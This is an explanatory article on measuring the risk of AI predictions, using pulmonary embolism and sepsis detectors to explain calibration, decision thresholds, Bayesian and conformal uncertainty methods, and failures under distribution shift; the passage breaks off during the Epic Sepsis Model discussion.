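# Measuring the risk of AI predictions, and why prediction systems fail in deployment

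## What is the risk of an AI prediction?

A prediction system is software that learns from past cases to estimate an unknown present or future fact about a new case. Hospitals use such systems to look for disease on scans, banks use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and welfare offices use them to choose which claims to review further. People act on these estimates before they know the truth. Prediction risk, in the broad sense, is how likely the system's predictions are to be wrong, together with how much harm the errors do.

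Pulmonary embolism, a clot that lodges in the arteries of the lungs, is a useful example because it can be fatal and hospitals already use software to look for it. To build this software, a developer gathers scans from a group of past patients, called the training population. Each scan has a label, the recorded outcome that counts as the right answer, which is usually a radiologist's verdict. The software adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit the labels well. It then turns each new patient's scan into a score, such as 0.2, which may or may not mean a 20% probability. If the score is above a threshold, the software flags the scan and someone acts on the flag. For example, a radiologist opens that scan first, or a nurse orders another test.

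The person using an AI prediction may see only a yes or no, without a probability. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, studied a pulmonary embolism detector from the company Aidoc across the 17 facilities of Emory University's health system, where radiologists get only a yes or no for each scan.

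### The patient at Elim Hospital

In February 2024 Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer and rector of the United Nations University, argued that an AI system's yes or no is not enough. His article, *Risks of AI Prediction Performance Should Be Measured*, imagines a man called Tinyiko arriving at Elim Hospital when no doctor is available. A nurse orders a lung x-ray and uses an AI system to judge whether he has an embolism. Marwala wants the system to give its confidence as well, for instance 80%, and wants regulators to require such measurement wherever the stakes are high. He calls measuring the risk "not only a technical requirement but also a social one", since failures also harm people outside the engineering team, such as misdiagnosed patients or neighbourhoods under predictive policing. He argues that they should have access to the risk information, and he expects this openness to build trust.

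The example is imprecise in places. The system first finds no embolism, but a few lines later it is 80% confident that Tinyiko has one. If the 80% referred to the first finding, the chance of a clot would be only 20%. The use of an x-ray is also odd, because Gunning, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, describe CT angiography, a scan of the lung arteries with contrast dye, as the gold standard for this diagnosis.

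Marwala had worked on the problem long before. Scurell, Marwala and Rubin (2007), in *Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism using Computational Intelligence*, trained a committee of 250 small neural networks on scans that compare where air and blood reach in the lungs. They had 179 cases from the Johannesburg area and used 125 for training and 54 for checking. The average of the 250 outputs gave the answer, and a wide spread among them meant low confidence. This system already had what Marwala now asks for, but its answers were still poor, with an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the chance that a random case with an embolism gets a higher score than a random case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

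Marwala writes that newer systems are beginning to exceed the accuracy of human doctors. The evidence for embolism is mixed. Gunning and colleagues cite work in which software outperformed radiologists, but Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, found the reverse at three hospitals in Xinjiang. The software alone reached an AUROC of about 0.81, radiologists alone reached 0.89 to 0.91, and the two together reached about 0.93.

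### Three meanings of prediction risk

People use "prediction risk" for at least three quantities, and data that measure one can be useless for measuring another. Even specialists conflate them. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022), for example, puts "performance and uncertainty" under one heading, beside fairness, privacy and other risks that an assessor can measure from a model and its data.

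The uncertainty of one prediction is how unsure the system is about a particular person, such as Tinyiko. A probability of 20% already expresses some of that uncertainty, because nobody knows whether he is the one in five. The 20% is also uncertain, since a slightly different training population would have produced a different number. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CRASH, a tool for patients with brain injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Most clinical models give only the estimate, without the interval.

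Models that look equally good can give the same patient very different probabilities. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models from the same 6,087 patients with suspected leg clots, using the same six facts about each patient. The AUROCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, the five probabilities were 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, and the threshold for action was 0.02. The lowest and highest came from models whose probabilities clearly disagreed with observed frequencies, but the other three also fell on both sides of the threshold. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compares 59,400 models that estimated the chance of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients. More training data reduced the disagreement that came from sampling, but the disagreement that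 came from modelling choices, and from differences between populations and measurement procedures, stayed large.

To measure this kind of uncertainty, an analyst needs either the training data and the ability to rebuild the model many times, or a technique that attaches a range to each output, mainly Bayesian or conformal methods. The analyst can't measure it from Tinyiko's own outcome, because a 20% risk is compatible with both a clot and no clot.

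A hospital manager who is choosing software has a different worry, namely everyone who will pass through the scanner. Here the relevant risk is the expected loss over a population:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

X is the information about a case, f(X) is the system's output, Y is the truth, L is the loss from outputting f(X) when the truth is Y, and E is the average over the population. For a yes-or-no output, the average loss is the sum of two terms, which Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) use to define the problem. The first is the base rate (the share of the population with the condition) times the miss rate times the loss from a miss. The second is the share without the condition times the false-alarm rate times the loss from a false alarm.

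Estimating R requires labelled cases from the population in which the system will work and a numerical loss for each kind of error. Both are harder to get than they sound. Measured performance can depend on the source of the labels. Scurell and colleagues mention an earlier embolism detector that reached an AUROC of 0.85 when angiography supplied the labels and 0.67 when physician consensus did. Medical records also don't contain a loss value for a missed clot.

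Predictions can also cause harm through the decisions people base on them. This harm depends on what doctors do with a flag and what they would have done without it, so measuring it requires a comparison. Gunning and colleagues planned to compare treatment decisions, intensive care admissions, bleeding, deaths and costs at a hospital in Bath, England, between the twelve months before the software arrived and the twelve months after. The study covered roughly 3,500 scans. It was not randomised, so anything else that changed between the two years could affect the result. Mansuri and colleagues had 30,678 scans and could measure detection precisely, but they say their study cannot show whether flags led to faster treatment or fewer deaths.

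There is little evidence of benefit so far. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) lists conflicting results even on speed, including a saving of 12 minutes per positive scan in one hospital study and a statistically insignificant 7 minutes in another. *ARRS: AI does not improve efficiency, outcomes in PE care* (2026), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers a study in which embolism software improved neither efficiency nor patient outcomes. One of the study's researchers suspected that the speed of the radiology report is not what limits outcomes.

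### Measuring a system on 1,000 patients

Most published figures describe performance over a population, and an invented example is enough to define them. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with a suspected embolism and 100 of them have one, a base rate of 10%. The system sorts them like this:

| | Embolism | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
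| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone, 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and that is only 90 of 270, or 33%. Two alarms in three are false. There are nine times as many patients without a clot as with one, so a modest error rate among them swamps the true alarms. In symbols, with π for the base rate:

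PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Marwala recommends it as the basis for measuring prediction risk. If the base rate falls to 1% and nothing else changes, PPV drops to about 4%.

Real tests behave in the same way. *Pre-CT risk stratification using the D-dimer/pCO₂ ratio in D-dimer–positive emergency department patients* (2025) reports on a ratio of two blood measurements, calculated without AI, that produced 74 true and 176 false alarms for embolism. Its sensitivity was 82.2%, its specificity 71.1% and its PPV 29.6%. The Emory software had almost the same base rate as the invented system (10.7%) and slightly lower sensitivity (86.8%). Its PPV was higher, at 92.3%, solely because its specificity was 99.1%.

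Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is a poor guide when the condition is rare. The invented system is right 81% of the time, while a system that never flagged anybody would be right 90% of the time and miss every clot. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reported that Aidoc's software matched radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health in New York. In the same study, the software missed 15% of the confirmed emboli, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy.

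Unlike all of these measures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold, because it uses only the order of the scores. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with an embolism and one without. If the flag is the only output, the patient with the embolism scores higher in 72% of pairs, the patient without one scores higher in 2%, and the two tie in 26%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85.

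Since only the order matters, AUROC is blind to the size of the numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that one could divide every probability from a cancer model by 100, so that no woman would ever qualify for advanced surgery, and leave its AUROC untouched. Calibration catches this. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of the cases given 20%, about 20% turn out true. Analysts usually check it by fitting a line on the scale of log-odds, where a probability p becomes log(p / (1 − p)):

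log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

The calibration slope is b, which should ideally be 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, that is, too close to 0 and 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a with b fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means that the probabilities are too high on average, and a positive one means that they are too low.

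Suppose the invented system gives each flagged patient a probability of 80% and every other patient 5%, while the true frequencies are 33% and 1.4%. The stated probabilities add up to about 250 embolisms, but only 100 occur. The calibration intercept is −2.0 and the slope is 0.83, but the AUROC is still 0.85, so a reader who saw only the AUROC would not know that the probabilities were too high. *Artificial intelligence for venous thromboembolism risk stratification in surgical patients* (2026) reviewed models that predict blood clots after surgery and found that every study reported an AUROC but only 12 reported calibration.

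### Where the threshold comes from

A probability leads to a decision only after someone has weighed the two possible errors against each other. Let p be the probability that a patient has an embolism, C_FP the cost of a needless CT scan and C_FN the cost of a missed embolism, each relative to the right choice for that patient. Scanning costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Not scanning costs p × C_FN. Scanning is therefore the better choice once

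p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for this rule in machine learning. If a missed embolism is nine times as harmful as a needless scan, t = 1 / (1 + 9), so the hospital should scan when the probability of an embolism is at least 10%.

With the same losses per error, the invented system's 10 misses add 90 units and its 180 false alarms add 180, so its expected loss is 270 per 1,000 patients, or R = 0.27. Scanning everybody would give a loss of 900, and so would scanning nobody. The system removes 70% of that loss even though most of its alarms are false. Its PPV of 33%, though it looks low, is well above the 10% at which a scan is worthwhile.

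All of this depends on the figure of nine, and reasonable people disagree about such numbers. Van Calster and colleagues describe a 10% threshold for advanced surgery on ovarian tumours, but clinicians from different countries gave them values from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts 19 needless operations for each one that removes a cancer, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts only one and a half. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation that testing for embolism does more harm than good below a probability of 1.8%. Under the simple formula, that threshold implies that a missed clot is about 55 times as bad as a needless work-up. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) argues that evaluators often treat the threshold as fixed and known when it is neither. It also treats rationing as a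 separate case. If a hospital has only twenty scanner slots a day, the patients with the twenty highest scores get them, and the formula no longer determines who is scanned.

Marwala's "social" requirement matters here because patients, clinicians and health systems weigh the two errors differently, and more computing power will not settle whose weights to use. At Emory, the screen shows only a flag, so a radiologist cannot apply a different threshold to a particular patient.

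How useful Tinyiko's 80% is depends on its calibration. At a 10% threshold, he should have a scan. He should have one even if the 80% refers to "no embolism", because the remaining 20% is still double the threshold, and a nurse who took that output as an all-clear would be making a serious mistake. But suppose no scanner is free and the nurse has to decide whether to start blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding and so have a higher threshold of 50%. Tinyiko should get the drug if 80% of patients with his score have an embolism, but not if only 33% do, as in the invented example. The nurse can't tell which is true from the screen and would need the recorded outcomes of many earlier patients like him.

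## How can a system say how sure it is of one prediction?

The 80% beside Tinyiko's scan could come from several places. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which output a number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer. A developer can show that number to the nurse with no extra work, but it can be badly misleading. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) describes a network for sorting pictures of clothes that gave a confidence of 0.94 to a picture unlike almost anything in its training data. It also ranked a wrong answer above a right one. Researchers have several ways of producing a more trustworthy number, but each depends on an assumption that can easily be false in a hospital.

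### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Suppose the developer has trained ten networks on the same scans from different random starting points and averages their outputs. Two patients each get an average probability of 50% for an embolism. All ten networks give 50% for the first patient, while five give 5% and five give 95% for the second.

The first patient's scan may be too blurred for a definite answer, and training on another 10,000 scans would not make it clearer. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Only new information about the patient, such as a blood test, would reduce it. The second patient may have an unusual anatomy that was rare in the training data, so the networks could fit that data and still disagree about this patient. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on more patients with similar anatomy would reduce it.

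Entropy puts numbers on the difference. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and zero at certainty. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, the average of the ten separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic. Both patients have a total of 1 bit. For the first, all of it is aleatoric. For the second, 0.29 bits are aleatoric and 0.71 are epistemic.

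Lahoti and colleagues add a third source, a model too simple for its task, and propose a remedy for each. People should take over ambiguous cases, while developers should collect more data where the training set is sparse and replace models that are too simple.

The split between kinds of uncertainty is less clear in practice. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from rodents. In their data, aleatoric uncertainty was not consistently better than total uncertainty at identifying moments where two human scorers disagreed about the stage, even though one would expect aleatoric uncertainty to be highest there.

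### Averaging over many models

The Bayesian approach, which Marwala recommends, treats the ten networks as a small sample from all the models that could explain the data. Write θ for a model's internal settings and D for the training data. The probability of outcome y for a patient with information x is then

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The first term inside the integral is one model's prediction, and the second, the posterior, is the weight given to that model. By Bayes' theorem, this weight is proportional to the product of how well the model fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand (the prior). If only three models were possible, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predictions of 10%, 20% and 60%, the combined prediction would be 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 23%.

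A real network has thousands or millions of settings, and nobody can compute the integral exactly. The usual substitute is to draw M models from the posterior and average their predictions:

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y|x,θ₁) + … + p(y|x,θ_M)]

Drawing settings from the posterior is the hard part. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful method, simulates a particle that moves through the space of settings and spends most of its time where the posterior is high. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on 512 specialised chips to find out what exact Bayesian prediction would look like. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. By comparison, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*,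 trained an ordinary network on the same photographs in 200 passes.

Variational methods need far less computation. They replace the posterior with a simpler shape, typically a separate bell curve for each setting, and adjust the curves until they are as close to the posterior as that shape allows. Storing a mean and a spread for each setting doubles the memory, and each prediction takes several runs of the network. One set of bell curves can also miss quite different models that fit the data equally well. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra memory. It repeats the prediction many times with one network, switching off different random parts each time, and averages the results.

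The ten networks in the example are a deep ensemble, which means they are trained separately and their predictions are averaged. Ten networks need ten times the training, memory and running time of one, and *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes that the running time can be a serious problem when answers must come immediately. But Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. The committee of networks in Marwala's 2007 embolism detector was an earlier, similar method.

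### Correcting a finished model

A hospital that has bought its software can't retrain it ten times, but if the software shows probabilities, the hospital can correct them with the calibration line from the previous section. It fits the line to labelled cases that were not used in training, then uses it to adjust each new probability. Temperature scaling, the most common version for neural networks, fits only one number, a constant T, and divides all the log-odds by it. A T above 1 pulls overconfident probabilities towards 50%.

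For the overconfident version of the invented system in the previous section, the line is

corrected log-odds = −1.84 + 0.83 × stated log-odds

and it lowers the probability for flagged patients from 80% to the true 33%, and for everyone else from 5% to 1.4%. It costs almost nothing to compute. But as Lahoti and colleagues point out, a correction of this kind keeps the cases in the same order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one will still rank above it.

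The correction also holds only for the population that supplied the labelled cases. Suppose the hospital starts scanning many more low-risk patients and the base rate falls to 1%, which cuts the PPV to about 4%. The screen still shows 33% for every flagged patient. With the 10% threshold for a CT scan, the hospital would send all of them for a CT when it should send none.

### Conformal prediction

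Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers (or an interval, if the outcome is a quantity) that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 labelled cases and an allowed error of 10%, it works as follows:

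1. Set aside the 99 cases before training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each of them a nonconformity score, which is high when the model was badly wrong. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. Its position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the allowed error. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
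4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible label would have, and keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with an 80% probability of an embolism, the set contains only "embolism". If the probability is 60%, the set contains both labels, so the radiologist can see that the prediction is uncertain.

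The new patient's true label is not yet known, but it also has a score, which makes 100 scores in all. The proof assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. It is no higher than the cut-off exactly when it is among those 90, and the true label is then in the set.

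This argument does not require a good model. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, but the sets would be large and useless.

The 90% is an average over both patients and possible draws of the calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true coverage (the share of sets that contain the truth) at one hospital has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

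An average over patients can also hide complete failure in one group. Suppose 5% of patients have an embolism and a model gives every patient a probability of 5%. Patients without an embolism then score 0.05 and patients with one score 0.95. About 94 of the 99 calibration cases score 0.05, so the cut-off is 0.05, and every new patient gets the set "no embolism". That set is right for 95% of patients, which is more than the method guarantees, but it is wrong for every patient who has an embolism.

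Separate cut-offs for patients with and without the condition would fix the problem in this example, and separate cut-offs for each ethnic or age group would do the same for those groups, but each group needs enough labelled cases of its own. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can provide a guarantee for each individual without assumptions about the data. Intuitively, nobody else in the calibration set has exactly Tinyiko's combination of facts, so the other patients' errors can't bound his.

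Exchangeability can also fail when the training and calibration data include repeated measurements of the same engine or patient. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports predictions of how long jet engines would last, based on repeated sensor readings. When the calibration cases were drawn as whole engines, split conformal intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines, against a target of 95%. When individual readings were drawn instead, so that the same engine could appear in both training and calibration, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst group. A hospital's intervals could fall short in the same way if scans of one patient appeared in both sets.

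### What happens when the cases change

All of these methods estimate uncertainty from past cases. Distribution shift, which is any difference between those cases and the ones the system handles in use, can therefore make each method's estimates unreliable, though in different ways.

| Method | What it assumes | How shift breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | The prior and the model are sensible beyond the training data | Settings that the training data never tested affect the answer |
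| Deep ensemble | The networks disagree where they are wrong | They can agree on a wrong answer, or disagree too little |
| Recalibration | The old link between score and frequency still holds | The correction is for the wrong population |
| Split conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | The cut-off is too low for the new errors |

In the standard early experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, each at five strengths. Their main measure of calibration was expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, an analyst groups predictions by stated confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and averages the gaps.

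| Method | Median error over all kinds of damage | Error exceeded in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Variational method | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Recalibration helped much less with severe damage than with mild damage. The ensemble performed best overall, but not in every test. On advertising data with scrambled categories, its median error was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for a single network and 0.113 for temperature scaling. In a test on bacterial DNA that included species absent from training, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

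The near-exact Bayesian networks beat ensembles of 50 networks on clean photographs, but on damaged ones they were the least robust of the methods that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), reports, for example, that on heavily pixelated photographs the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, while a single ordinary network was right 69% of the time.

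Their explanation starts with a pixel that is black, and so has the value zero, in every training image. The network multiplies that pixel by a setting, but the product is always zero, so the data contain no information about the setting. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, and each model in the average has a random value for it. If noise makes the pixel nonzero in a new image, these random values disrupt the prediction. Ordinary training pushes unused settings to zero, so the noise has no effect. A scan margin that is blank at one hospital and carries printed text at another could cause the same problem. A prior that keeps the unused settings small reduced the problem in their tests.

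Recent experiments mostly agree with the older ones. Sørensen and colleagues trained networks on recordings from ordinary mice and tested them on five groups of animals that differed in genes, laboratory or species. One network's F1 score, which balances missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100, fell from 89.7 to 76.0 on the new groups, while an ensemble of ten networks scored 82.1. The squared error of the probabilities was 24.2 for the single network, 23.9 after temperature scaling and 16.2 for the ensemble. Each group had only 4 to 28 recordings.

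In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models that classify satellite images, temperature scaling didn't reduce calibration error under heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with it and 0.400 without it. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found the same weakness in software that locates objects in three dimensions, though corrections that accounted for how unusual each input was did better. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble's calibration error was 0.007 on clean photographs and 0.206 on the most heavily damaged ones, while its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls calibration on familiar data "a weak predictor of behavior under shift", so a buyer can't predict a system's calibration error on damaged images from its error on clean ones.

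Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods that give intervals instead of probabilities, using seven engineering datasets. The target coverage, meaning the share of intervals that contain the true value, was 95%. On familiar cases, the conformal methods reached at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. On cases beyond the range or conditions of the training data, the 11 methods that always gave an answer had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

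In one dataset, models learned to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25%, and then had to predict for buildings with 40%. The models were made of decision trees, which can't extrapolate, so they repeated what they had learned at 25%, about 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, when the true average was 25.4. Split conformal prediction based the margin around that figure on buildings for which the models had been accurate, so the margin included the true value for only 3% of the buildings with 40% glazing.

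A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method whose intervals widen with distance from the training data. With default settings, its intervals covered every case in a dataset on ship engines, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes and therefore useless to an engineer. The ensemble's intervals widened where its errors grew, but too little, and their average coverage was 60%.

The mildest shift was the one most like a hospital's. Models trained on a street carbon monoxide sensor's readings from before December were tested on its readings from December to March. The ensemble's coverage was between 77% and 84% over those months, compared with at least 93% on earlier readings held back from training, so a check in November would not have revealed the coming drop.

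### Reweighting, adapting and declining to answer

Weighted conformal prediction repairs the cut-off when the mix of cases has changed but the relation between facts and outcomes has not. Each calibration case gets a weight:

w(x) = frequency of such cases now / frequency of such cases in the calibration data

The cut-off becomes the score at which the cases, sorted by score, reach 90% of the total weight. Estimating the weights requires data on the new patients but not their outcomes, which is an advantage in a hospital.

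The new patient's own weight also counts towards the total, and her score is unknown and could be very high. Suppose one type of patient made up 1 of the 99 calibration cases but makes up 20% of patients now. Each patient of this type has a weight of about 20, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.8. When another patient of this type arrives, her weight is about 17% of the total. The calibration cases make up only the other 83%, so no cut-off can cover 90% of the total weight. The method then returns every possible label, which is uninformative.

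In experiments by Lawal and colleagues, when the new cases differed sharply from the old, the method gave no usable answer for 85% of them on average. Its coverage on the rest was usually close to 95%, but on a concrete-strength dataset it answered only 3% of cases, and its coverage of those was 67%. Better weights would not have helped much. Under milder shift, where the researchers knew the exact weights, using them made the method abstain slightly more often (28% of cases against 26%). The method abstained mainly because it had too few relevant calibration cases. Reweighting also can't correct errors that arise when the same facts now lead to different outcomes, because the weights depend only on the facts.

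Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It changes the allowed error after every case:

new allowance = old allowance + γ × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the allowance from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it from 10% to 10.1%. Because the allowance can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the decreases from misses and the increases from successes have to nearly cancel in the long run. After 10,000 cases, the error rate is within about one percentage point of 10%, however the data changed.

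But the method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. It therefore suits electricity demand, which is known within the hour, better than embolism, where a patient sent home without a scan may never get a confirmed diagnosis. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the method can meet it despite making too many errors for one group of patients in one week, if it is overcautious for everyone else for a month.

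A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. The costs from the previous section show when this is worthwhile. Suppose a needless scan costs 1, a missed embolism 9 and a specialist's review 0.5, and assume for simplicity that the specialist is always right. If p is the probability of an embolism, leaving the patient unscanned costs 9p on average and scanning costs 1 − p, so review has the lowest average cost when p is between 5.6% and 50%. In the rodent study, setting aside the most uncertain cases worked better with ensembles. The error rate among the remaining cases, averaged over every possible share of cases set aside, fell from 0.054 with a single network to 0.027 with ten.

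The calculation fails if the probability is wrong. A patient who has a clot never reaches the specialist if the model confidently puts the chance of one at 2%. Lahoti and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. This works without access to the first model's internals, but it needs the original training data, which a hospital that buys its software will seldom have. Declining to predict also moves work to people, and a system that declines 85% of its cases leaves hospital staff with almost as much reading as before.

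### Language models

A language model can express confidence in two ways. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to each option in a multiple-choice question. It can also write a sentence such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates that sentence the same way it generates any other text, so the 90% need not match how often the model is right when it writes this.

The best-known evidence on this dates from 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training, but much less well calibrated after the further training that made it a helpful assistant. Miao Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence models expressed in words was usually too high, mostly between 80% and 100%. Both studies tested models several generations older than today's, so neither result is a reliable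 guide to how current models behave.

Some training methods protect calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small open model, on one set of school science questions and reported that its calibration method still worked on other question sets. This result does not establish whether answers with a written "90% sure" are right nine times in ten. A clinic can check this by collecting a few hundred such answers to its own questions and counting how many were correct. It would have to repeat the check each time the model changes.

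### How good is the case for Bayesian methods?

In his article for the United Nations University, Marwala concedes that Bayesian methods need a lot of computing and money. But cost is no longer the strongest objection, because any company that can train one network can train five, and Marwala points to work that has made Bayesian calculations cheaper.

The harder problem is that "Bayesian" covers methods with opposite results. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that a deep ensemble is a form of Bayesian inference, with a prior learned from the data. If so, the most robust method in many of these experiments supports Marwala's view. But the run that took the equivalent of 60 million training passes was Bayesian under any definition, and it came last on damaged photographs. Combining the two approaches also gives mixed results. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues found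 in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) that large ensembles of ordinary networks beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data but lost to them on unfamiliar data.

Marwala has a stronger case for asking that a system state its uncertainty at all. Bayesian averaging is a good way to produce that estimate, and it combines well with conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates show that a Bayesian model's probabilities can serve as the nonconformity scores, so that the coverage guarantee no longer depends on the prior. But a regulator who required systems to be Bayesian would approve the 44% system along with the good ones. Evidence of good calibration on recent patients at the hospital in question would be a safer requirement.

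## Why do systems that passed their tests do worse in a new place?

A hospital that buys a prediction system usually receives results from tests on patients elsewhere. External validation means testing the finished system on data from a place that wasn't involved in building it. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known system to do badly in such a test. It warns hospital staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable.

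Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications. It turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

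### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert at every score of 6 or more, their counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
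| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model alerted on 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, about double the base rate of 6.6%. Of the 843 correct alerts, 660 were for patients who received antibiotics in time. Only the other 183 could have led to earlier treatment, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one who might have benefited.

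### Billing codes as labels

Epic used billing codes to label which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh says these codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis because departments and hospitals bill differently. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria, such as signs of infection together with a failing organ.

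Diagnosis codes can miss most cases of a disease. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* reports that only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases in its sample had the right code. Among cases where nobody had written the word "sepsis" in the patient's chart, only 5.5% did. A model trained on these codes partly learns which patients doctors describe as septic.

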